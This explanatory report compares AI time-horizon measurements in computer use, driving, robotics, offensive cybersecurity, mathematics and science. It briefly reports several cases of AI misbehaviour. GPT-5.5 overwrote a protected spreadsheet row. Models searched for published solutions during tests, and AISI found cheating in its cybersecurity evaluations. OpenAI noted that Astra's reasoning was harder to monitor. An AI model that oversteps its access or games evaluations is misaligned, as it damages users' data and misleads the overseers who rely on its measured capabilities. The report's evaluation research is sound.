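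Time horizons are still much shorter in computer use than in software. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Opus 5, had a software horizon of about 12 hours, 12 to 27 times as long as this estimate for Opus 5 in computer use. Software horizons were roughly at the level of this estimate, up to an hour, in early 2025, so computer use is about a year and a half behind. In 2025, METR put the lag at two years, but neither figure is precise enough to show that it has shrunk.

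Agents can also do some computer-use tasks by programming instead of operating the screen. GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, direct file edits or other programmatic methods in 71% of its attempts at the longer tasks. When Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with code tools, the top models scored two to three points higher for a third to half of the cost. But in the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. The horizon for computer use therefore depends partly on whether a task lets the agent avoid the screen.

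### Driving

A drive can last any length of time, so METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on a one-hour task. It assumed that failures were equally likely at every moment, so it did not need to estimate separately how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer.

METR's data on Tesla's driving software came from a website called Tesla FSD Tracker. METR dropped software versions with few recorded miles and gave city and highway driving equal weight. At the resulting doubling time of about 20 months, the software's time horizon would have doubled less than once in the 16 months in which the time horizon for computer use doubled about five times.

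The way METR defined the horizon doesn't explain the slow growth in driving. Doubling the driving horizon requires the software to fail half as often on a given trip. On METR's software tasks, with a slope of 0.6, doubling the horizon reduces the odds of failing a given task by about 45%, which is nearly the same improvement. A more serious concern is that drivers may try newer versions on harder roads, which would make the distance between disengagements grow more slowly than the software improves.

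A 50% horizon doesn't show whether a car is reliable enough to drive itself. Epoch AI gives autonomous vehicles as the classic example of work that needs much higher reliability. Suppose a car averages ten hours between disengagements. Its 50% horizon is almost seven hours, but it needs help on about one in 20 half-hour trips. To complete 9,999 out of 10,000 such trips without help, it would have to average 5,000 hours between disengagements. That would take nine more doublings, or 15 years at Tesla's rate.

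This calculation is probably too strict as a safety test, because drivers often take over when no crash was about to happen. But it shows why progress can look fast on a horizon chart while a car still needs a human driver.

Driverless taxis have no driver to take over, so they need a different measure. The nearest equivalents are how often the cars need remote help, get stuck or crash. METR reports that Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell how to interpret the claim.

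METR's estimate therefore shows slower growth for one company's system up to mid-2025. It can't show how fast the best driverless systems are improving, or what the time horizon for driving was at the end of 2026. The level of the driving horizon also can't be compared with software's, because a long drive is mostly a series of short problems.

### Robotics

Robots improved quickly in 2026, partly because researchers began to control them with general-purpose AI models. Researchers had usually trained a policy, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Policies often do worse when the scene or the wording of the instruction changes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper by Grid Robotics, reports that within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, general models working as agents matched or beat specially trained policies on many robotics benchmarks.

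In these systems, the general model plans the task and calls other programs to recognise objects, plan movements or grasp things. If the grasping program reports that it has picked up a cup, but a camera on the robot's wrist shows the cup still on the shelf, the model can look from another side and try a different grip. Computer-use agents recover from failed clicks in much the same way.

These results don't yet establish a trend in time horizons. Tests of Astra on RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark, differed in how much they told it about the tasks and how many actions they allowed. In another experiment, adding a memory of earlier attempts improved performance substantially while the planning model and the trained policy stayed the same. A higher score may therefore come from a better model, a better set-up or easier test conditions.

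A horizon would also require success rates on tasks that we know how long people take to do. For the robot-arm tasks in RLBench, METR had only the length of recorded demonstrations, which is a poor substitute for how long a person would need because it depends on how fast the arm moves. Kwa's estimate of two minutes for making coffee is closer to what a horizon should measure, but it was a rough guess about one job and a model from 2025.

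Computer use is easier to test and practise than robotics because its environments are cheaper to copy, quicker to reset and easier to score automatically. *OSWorld 2.0* ran many desktops at once on rented servers, started every attempt from the same state and scored most of the work with programs. With real robots, each simultaneous attempt needs its own robot. If the task is to put a cup on a table, someone has to move the cup back after each attempt and replace it if it breaks. Scoring is also harder, because a program must work out from cameras or other sensors whether the cup is on the table. Simulators solve much of this, but policies trained in them tend to remain specialised to particular tasks and robot bodies.

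The physical world also keeps changing while a model is processing. Computer-use agents have a mild version of this problem. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a pop-up moves after the agent sees it but before the agent clicks, so the click misses. A robot with the same delay might hit someone who has just walked into the room. Grid Robotics' proposed design therefore leaves balance and movement to fast controllers, with a separate monitor that can stop the robot without waiting for the general model.

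These obstacles give good reason to expect shorter horizons in robotics than in software, but the benchmark results don't show how much shorter, or whether robots' horizons are growing more slowly. The gains after Astra's release were fast, but they cover only a few months and come from tests that differ too much to compare.

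## How fast is the horizon growing in offensive cybersecurity?

Offensive cybersecurity means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Since late 2024, its time horizon has doubled about every five months, roughly as fast as the software horizon. The horizon's length is much less certain than its growth rate. Three groups have published estimates since mid-2025, ranging from six minutes to 14 hours. Models improved a great deal over that period, but much of the spread comes from how the groups determined how long tasks take people and how much text they let models read and write during a task.

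Most of the tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. These challenges suit horizon studies because software can check the flag, and some contests record how long human teams took.

### The first estimate: six minutes

Sean Peters, a software engineer, made the first estimate in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), a self-funded hobby project. Peters applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Two of these, CyBashBench and NL2Bash, consist of short terminal commands that take an expert one second to four minutes. The other three are collections of capture-the-flag tasks: InterCode-CTF for beginners, NYU CTF for university students, and CyBench from professional-level contests. The hardest CyBench task took the first successful team 25 hours.

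Peters tested nine models and fitted a trend to the seven that were the best available at release, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The horizon doubled about every five months, and the best models in mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Peters compared those six minutes with a software horizon of about an hour, a 10-fold gap. METR later estimated the software horizon of o3, which Peters also tested, at 110 minutes, so the gap was closer to 18-fold.

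Peters thought some of the gap might be real. Security tasks often require long exploration with little feedback, and one wrong step can ruin everything that follows, while programmers have more chances to find and fix mistakes. But he also doubted his figures for how long the tasks take humans. Only CyBench came with recorded times, which were those of the first team to solve each task, often made up of some of the world's best players. He had used these times as reference points for the other contest tasks, and in a discussion on the forum LessWrong he agreed that this could explain much of the gap. METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers shows how much completion times can depend on who does the task.

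His study had other weaknesses, which he listed himself:

- He estimated most of the remaining times with help from an AI model, and relied on it more as the tasks got longer.
- Each model had only one attempt per task. The small o4-mini came out slightly ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably by chance.
- Models could use a tool at most 15 or 25 times on each contest task, which may have stopped some attempts too early.
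- Many of the tasks had almost certainly appeared in the models' training data. Peters also caught models searching the web for published solutions until he restricted their network access.

The last of these would make the horizon too long, and the limit on tools would make it too short, so the net error is hard to judge.

### Human times from security professionals

In November 2025 Peters announced that he and Jack Payne were extending the study. They planned to run each task several times, pay a security expert to estimate human times, and add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, two benchmarks based on vulnerabilities in real software. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study in 2026 that uses the same seven benchmarks, so it is not an independent check on the first study.

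According to *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), the horizon on Lyptus's 291 offensive cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Ten offensive security professionals calibrated the human times for the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours, both above the two trend lines.

If the horizon doubles every 5.7 months and was three hours in February 2026, it would have been about an hour in mid-2025, or somewhat less because the newest models were above the trend line. Peters's figure for mid-2025 was six minutes. The two studies share five benchmarks, so most of this difference probably comes from how they measured the horizon.

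The human times in the Lyptus study differ a lot from those in Peters. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the Lyptus study, gives a range of 4.5 to 41 minutes for InterCode-CTF, where Peters had ten seconds to ten minutes. The longest time in CyBashBench rose from 30 seconds to 5.6 minutes. Lyptus used fewer tasks than Peters, but leaving tasks out can't increase the longest time, so the professionals' times were probably well above his for many easy tasks. Times for the hardest tasks fell, with the longest in CyBench dropping from 25 hours to 6.3.

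Longer times for easy tasks raise the horizon, and a narrower range of times slows its measured growth. Peters's tasks ran from one second to 25 hours, or about 16.5 doublings. Those in the Lyptus study ran from five seconds to 6.8 hours, or about 12 doublings. If models had progressed through the same tasks at the same pace, the narrower range alone would have lengthened a doubling time of five months to nearly seven.

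The effect is largest for the oldest models. GPT-2 had a horizon of 30 seconds in the Lyptus study, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Extending Peters's trend line back to 2019 gives GPT-2 a horizon of a small fraction of a second, while METR's figure for software is two seconds.

This matters for the long-run doubling time of 9.8 months, which looks much slower than METR's 6.4 months (196 days). From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 8.6 times in the Lyptus study and 14.4 times in METR's. Two-thirds of the difference comes from the starting point, so the long-run comparison depends more on how long people take over very short tasks than on what recent models can do.

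### The UK AI Security Institute's estimates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has better data on human times. Experts were timed completing over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. The tasks are self-contained, and the longest takes 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timed attempts at those.

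AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came out in late 2024. This estimate is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

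Two models that AISI tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were far above the trend. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. Because the models almost never failed on long tasks, AISI could not tell where either one's success rate starts to drop. It left open whether the results were a single jump or the start of faster growth.

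Both models also completed a longer exercise, a 32-step attack on AISI's simulated corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. One exercise isn't enough to calculate a horizon, and this network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it and the agent started with access.

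A measure that doesn't use human completion times gives some support for a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The index includes AISI's results, so the two findings share some data. The index also mostly measures how well models exploit weaknesses they have been told about. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding new ones, because companies had greatly increased their spending on the search at the same time.

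Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity benchmarks. This doesn't settle whether growth has sped up, because at AISI's earlier rate the horizon would lengthen by only about a third in two months.

AISI had not published a newer doubling time on its blog by 26 October 2026. In July it reported finding cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. Counting such cheating as success would make the estimated horizon too long.

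### How much the token budget matters

AISI's main update in the second half of 2026 showed that its horizon estimates depend on its token limit. In *More compute, more capability*, published in July, the best models had an 80% horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because it is longer than any task in the suite as of May.

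A larger token budget also makes growth look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If that held for the whole period since late 2024, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 2.9.

A fixed token budget affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its own tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks and recorded the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. That minimum rose by a factor of about 1.6 to 2 with each doubling of the time a human needs for the task. An agent with a small budget therefore gets a full attempt at short tasks but runs out of tokens on long ones, so the fitted curve understates its ability. This error grows over time because newer models can solve more of the long tasks if they have enough tokens.

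Larger token budgets used to help little, because older models tended to get stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that this had changed with models released around November 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A day of a security expert's time costs much more, so results with the larger budget are a realistic guide to what someone could get from these models.

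The Lyptus study shows a similar effect. Its main results use two million tokens per task. When Lyptus reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

Some of that increase may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. With a slope of 0.6, and if attempts were independent, retrying each failed task once would raise the horizon from 3.1 hours to about 8.6. The real effect of retrying is smaller because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. AISI's comparison largely avoids this problem by counting only successes that came within the budget. Its figures imply that using five times as many tokens lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold, not far below the 3.4-fold increase Lyptus found.

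Software tasks also need large token budgets, but the benefit may level off sooner than in cybersecurity. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that all ten models they studied on AISI's cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. On TerminalBench, which tests work in a command-line terminal, going from 7.3 million to ten million added 1.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues point out that evaluators already give models fairly large budgets on these two benchmarks. With smaller budgets, software scores also depend heavily on the number of tokens.

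A comparison between domains can therefore mislead even if both use the same budget, because the limit may cut off more attempts in one domain than the other. In a July note, METR (2026) recommends reporting a plain score only where extra spending makes little difference. Where it makes a large difference, the measure has to take spending into account.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Tasks | Human times | Limit per task | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
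|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 552, from five benchmarks | Mostly estimates made with AI help | 15 or 25 tool uses on contest tasks | 6 minutes (50%) | 5 months since 2019 |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | 291, from seven benchmarks | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 3.1 to 3.2 hours (50%) | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| Lyptus, failures rerun | The same | The same | 10 million tokens | 10.5 hours (50%), one model | Not given |
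| AISI, smaller budget | AISI's own suite | Over a third timed, the rest expert estimates | 2.5 million tokens | About 2 hours (80%) in July 2026 | 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026 |
| AISI, larger budget | The same | The same | 50 million tokens | About 14 hours (80%) in July 2026 | Trend about 60% steeper over the past year |

The token budget has the clearest effect, since changing it lengthened the horizon sevenfold in AISI's tests, which kept the tasks, models and human times the same. Human times probably account for much of the tenfold difference between Peters and Lyptus in mid-2025. Peters's strict limit on tool use must also have contributed, but nobody has measured the two effects separately.

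The choice of tasks seems to matter less. Lyptus and AISI used different tasks but similar budgets, and both took their human completion times from professionals. Lyptus's trend implies a 50% horizon of about 100 minutes in September 2025, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. AISI's 80% horizon for that model was 16 minutes. In software, the 50% horizon is usually four to six times the 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds in cybersecurity, AISI's figure corresponds to a 50% horizon of 64 to 96 minutes, close to Lyptus's.

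The two groups also agree on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. Lyptus estimated a lag of 5.7 months, and in July 2026 AISI found one of four to seven months. Like a doubling time, this lag would stay the same if every estimate of how long the tasks take humans were off by the same factor.

### Cybersecurity compared with software

There is no clear difference between the horizons in offensive cybersecurity and software. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks and 3.2 hours on the cybersecurity tasks in the Lyptus study, slightly less than a fourfold gap. Errors in the human completion times could produce a gap that large even if the true horizons were equal, and Lyptus's small token budget also lowers the cybersecurity figure.

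Results for the most recent models are similar. METR estimated a software horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. At the usual ratio, that corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly three to four hours. For the best models in cybersecurity, AISI reports two hours with the smaller budget and 14 with the larger one, so which domain appears to be ahead depends on the budget.

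Recent growth is also similar. AISI calculated that METR's 80% software horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, compared with every 4.7 months in cybersecurity. The software figure is within the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI found by leaving out one model at a time.

The Lyptus study suggests that the horizon is growing more slowly in cybersecurity than in software. Since 2024, it has doubled every 5.7 months in the Lyptus study, compared with about every 3 and 3.5 months on METR's two software suites. Lyptus's two-million-token budget could explain most of the difference. If a larger budget made Lyptus's trend 60% steeper, as it did AISI's, the doubling time would be about 3.6 months. But AISI's result comes from different tasks and a shorter period, so the horizon may still be growing somewhat more slowly in cybersecurity.

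Similar results in software and offensive cybersecurity are weak evidence about less closely related work. METR's software suite already includes some cybersecurity tasks, and both kinds of work depend heavily on reading, writing and running code.

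## Do mathematics and science follow the software trend?

AI has improved at least as fast in mathematics as in software since mid-2025, but its time horizon in mathematics can no longer be measured. The best models solve nearly all the problems in the hardest test with known answers. They have also begun to solve problems that no person had solved, and nobody knows how long those would take a person. In science, models score close to the maximum on exam questions. Their scores on tasks closer to research are lower and more uneven, and OpenAI reports these scores without saying how long the tasks take people, which is needed to calculate a time horizon.

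### From contest problems to FrontierMath

METR's 2025 time horizons for mathematics came from school contests, and the horizon on Mock AIME doubled about every three months. METR suggested FrontierMath as a possible next step because it had a much higher ceiling, but it lacked data on how long humans take to solve its problems.

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, with 300 unpublished problems ranging from hard undergraduate questions to early doctoral research. The leading models solved fewer than 2%. Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, followed in July 2025. Most of its contributors were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each did a few weeks of research and condensed it into a question whose answer a program could check. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath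 Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

AI systems had solved each of them at least once within 14 months. The middle scores below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the last three come from OpenAI.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
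| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

Part of the jump from 38% to 83% may come from the corrections. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. A model that answers correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. If all 19 problems had wrong official answers, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original version.

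OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. There is no sign that this access helped its models. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on the other 20, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Nobody has timed people on these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives only a rough guide: a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. Astra's score matches 40 correct answers on the 41 unpublished Tier 4 problems. If every Tier 4 problem took eight hours, that score would give a 50% horizon of about 570 hours with METR's usual slope of 0.6, or 67 hours with a slope of 1.2. One more wrong answer would lower the 570-hour estimate to about 250 hours.

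The growth rate is a little more informative, because it does not depend on the eight-hour guess. The rise from 5% to 97.6% represents about 11 doublings at a slope of 0.6, or one every 39 days. At a slope of 1.2, it represents five and a half, or one every 77 days. Both rates are faster than METR's software estimates of 89 to 131 days per doubling for recent models. However, the two scores come from different versions of the test, and each is so close to an end of the scale that a small error could greatly change the estimated growth rate.

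Human time may also be a poor guide to how hard these problems are for AI. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last Tier 4 problem that AI solved. QbitAI reported him as saying that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. A specialist might need days to derive an answer that a model can find by computing many cases and spotting the pattern, so success on such a problem doesn't show that the model can do several days of mathematical reasoning.

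The model that leads in mathematics doesn't always lead in software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks. It scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These indexes combine benchmark scores and don't use task lengths, so they can't be converted into time horizons. But they show that a developer's gains can differ between the two domains.

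### How much of the growth depends on written reasoning?

Models that solve hard mathematics problems usually write out long chains of reasoning first. A June 2026 study estimated horizons for models that had to answer without written reasoning. Their horizon doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 days for agents with tools.

If the two trends are comparable, models would still have had about half as many doublings without written reasoning. The other half would come from reasoning at length, tools, or both. The comparison can't show how much is due to reasoning alone, because an agent can also run code and check its results, while the model it is compared with must answer at once. The study's results for individual domains were noisy, so they are weak evidence on whether mathematics depends more on written reasoning than other work does.

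Newer models may also need to write less to solve the same problem. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and said one reason was that Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to need its written reasoning on complex tasks.

### Problems without a human completion time

People have solved some research problems without recording how long it took. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In October 2026 it gave five AI systems 24 hours to work on ten such problems without human help, and thirty experts graded the results. First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, while ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. An entrant built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none.

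Each First Proof problem had a known proof of at most 12 pages. The length of a proof is a poor guide to how long it took to find, since a mathematician may spend months on a two-page argument. Contributors to First Proof could in principle record their hours, but the person who posed a problem would still have had a head start over an AI system or a colleague who saw only the final question.

A problem that no person has solved has no human completion time to record. The most famous example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026)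 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof is correct. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

METR bases a task's length on the times of people who completed it, and no such times exist for this problem. The 167 years between the conjecture and the proof can't be used instead, because they measure how long the problem stayed open, not how many hours anyone worked on it.

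The adjusted length METR used for Mock AIME doesn't solve the problem either. It counts the time people would spend until somebody succeeded, so if nobody has, we can't put an upper limit on the total. The hours mathematicians have already spent on the Riemann hypothesis suggest a minimum, but nobody knows how many there have been, and the true length could be far greater.

Expert estimates would be little better. METR uses them for software tasks that nobody completed, but its experts can compare those tasks with similar ones that people have finished. It is also too late to time people on the Riemann hypothesis, because they could now study the proof.

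Even with a reliable human time, METR could not fit a horizon without data on an agent's failures as well as its successes. In Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, the mathematician Terence Tao complains that in most announcements of AI results, companies publish the successes but not the failures. Another obstacle is that Alpöge worked with Claude, while METR measures what an agent can do alone.

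How long a problem has been open can be a misleading sign of its difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI has solved were obscure and had been forgotten. The solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. Even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to an existing method. A question open for 60 years might therefore take a person a week to solve if they happened to try the right thing.

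Adamczewski and Bloom tried to measure AI performance on unsolved problems without relying on how long tasks take humans. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 open conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

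Additional attempts at the same conjectures, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Working time of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| 74, on colouring infinite graphs | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548, on trees inside graphs | 1 of 3 | 20 hours |
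| 571, on the number of edges in graphs | 1 of 3 | 41 hours |

Astra made 172 further attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and resolved none, so for most conjectures it either succeeded every time or failed every time. As in software, a single success rate does not show this pattern.

The hours in the table are the AI's working time, which depends on the model's speed and how many copies run at once, so they can't serve as a horizon. For example, Smithsonian Magazine reported that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. That adds up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent, but neither the 88 hours nor the total shows how long a mathematician would have needed.

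Cost is easier to compare. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that the expected cost of resolving one of their conjectures is about $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. If later models attempt the same conjectures with the same budget, their success rates will show whether AI is improving, but not whether it is improving faster than in software, where progress is measured in different units.

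All these tests also leave out a large part of mathematical research, which is deciding what to prove. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work discovering the right statements is much harder than proving them. Choosing a question has no obvious end point, so it would be hard to time even if mathematicians were willing to take part.

### Answering science questions and doing science

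METR based its time horizon for science on GPQA Diamond alone. By 2025, the strongest models did nearly as well on the benchmark's long questions as on its short ones.

Near the maximum score, a model makes only a few mistakes, and those may come from ambiguous wording or errors in the official answers. Such faults are as likely in a short question as in a long one. The fitted curve of success against question length then becomes almost flat, and would fall to the halfway point only at a length far beyond that of any question in the test. METR suspected that faulty official answers might explain one model's unexpectedly long horizon on GPQA, and suggested an analysis to check.

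Scores have since risen further. OpenAI lists six recent models, with scores from 92.6% to 96.0%. If all the questions took the same time, then at a slope of 0.6, and after a correction for guessing among four options, the lowest score implies a horizon 13 times the length of a question and the highest implies 28 times. At a slope of 0.25, the lowest that METR accepted, the highest score implies almost 3,000 times. If 4% of the official answers were wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would also score about 96%, and its true horizon would have no limit.

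GPQA therefore shows that models can answer this kind of question, but it can't show how fast they are improving now. It was never a test of research, which also involves choosing what to study, running experiments or analyses, and noticing when a result is wrong. OpenAI's scores on more specialised science benchmarks leave more room for progress:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
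| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| MedChemBench, an internal OpenAI test | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |

The same change of model made a large difference on one benchmark and almost none on others, so a single growth rate for "science" would hide most of the variation. If the scores are success rates, the odds of success rose more than sixfold on Terminal-Bench Science but by only about a quarter on GeneBench Pro. At a slope of 0.6, that would be three doublings of the horizon on Terminal-Bench Science and a third of a doubling on GeneBench Pro. Anthropic's models improved by a similar amount on Terminal-Bench Science, from 21.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 52.6% for Fable 5.1.

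OpenAI gives no human completion times for these tests, so the results cannot be used to estimate the current horizon or its doubling time. In 2025, METR also listed ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, among the benchmarks that still needed human times. Of the science benchmarks discussed here, only GPQA has human times.

Laboratory work would also require deciding what to time. An experiment in which cells grow for two weeks may need only three hours of a biologist's attention. Under METR's definition, its length could be three hours or two weeks, depending on whether waiting time counts. The choice would change the horizon about a hundredfold.

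### Has the rate of discovery increased?

If AI can do longer and harder work, people should be making more discoveries with it. Tracking discoveries is therefore a way to check the horizon trends without measuring how long tasks take humans. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for changes in public records of discoveries, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. Their paper, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, a probable one in mathematics, and no clear one in algorithms. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

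The change was clearest for vulnerabilities:

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

AI tools or AI security companies received credit for most of the additional reports in cURL and OpenSSL, but for only a small share in Firefox and Microsoft products. Serious vulnerabilities generally increased less than minor ones. Records of vulnerabilities that attackers had used also grew much more slowly, though these records can lag discovery by months or years.

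In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers posted to a large public archive rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. More papers don't necessarily mean more important results, so METR also examined lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. From 2019 to 2025, people resolved just under two problems a year on a list of 100 by Ben Green. By August 2026, two more and half of another had been resolved, with AI used in two of these three results. This rate is faster, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the increase. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, no solutions were credited to AI, and problems had recently been solved more slowly than before.

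Algorithms showed the least change. METR examined seven records, including the speed of training a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the best proven limit on the work needed to multiply large matrices. AI had contributed to two of the seven. One AI system cut the 2.59-second record for training an image classifier by about 23%, but earlier human improvements had been as large. Stockfish continued to gain about 50 rating points a year.

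This result fits poorly with a simple reading of the software trend. Improving an algorithm is much closer to METR's software tasks than proving a theorem is, yet the records for algorithms did not speed up. This may be partly because a result counts as a record only if it beats the best previous human result. If the next improvement required 100 hours of expert work, an agent's horizon could grow from one hour to ten without the agent setting a record. Discoveries would then appear suddenly, even though the horizon had grown steadily.

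METR offers several other explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on other searches, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. AI may be better suited to some kinds of problem. Companies may keep their algorithmic improvements secret, so the public records wouldn't include them. Some records may be too poor for a change to be visible. Because of these differences, a discovery rate can't be converted into a horizon, and a faster rate in one domain doesn't prove that models are improving faster there.

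The evidence for mathematics strengthened after August. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and METR counted only one as solved when it wrote its note. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. OpenAI probably spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes solution, so some of the speed-up reflects how much companies now spend on famous problems.

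## How long are the AI research tasks that models can complete?

AI models complete much longer tasks on benchmarks than in AI researchers' daily work. By May 2026, the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks was at least 16 hours. OpenAI's records of the work its researchers gave to agents imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October. The growth rates are closer, with OpenAI's figures implying a doubling about every five months, compared with every three to four months on METR's tasks.

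AI research is useful for comparing domains because it involves a lot of programming but also decisions that no program can check, such as which experiment is worth running. METR and OpenAI both published new evidence on this domain in November 2026. METR tested models on tasks it wrote, while OpenAI examined work that its researchers needed done.

### METR's tasks of up to 200 hours

METR's January suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks, the longest of which is about 200 hours, or five working weeks.

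The longest task would take a person more than a month, so METR had few human baselines for the new tasks and had to estimate many of their lengths.

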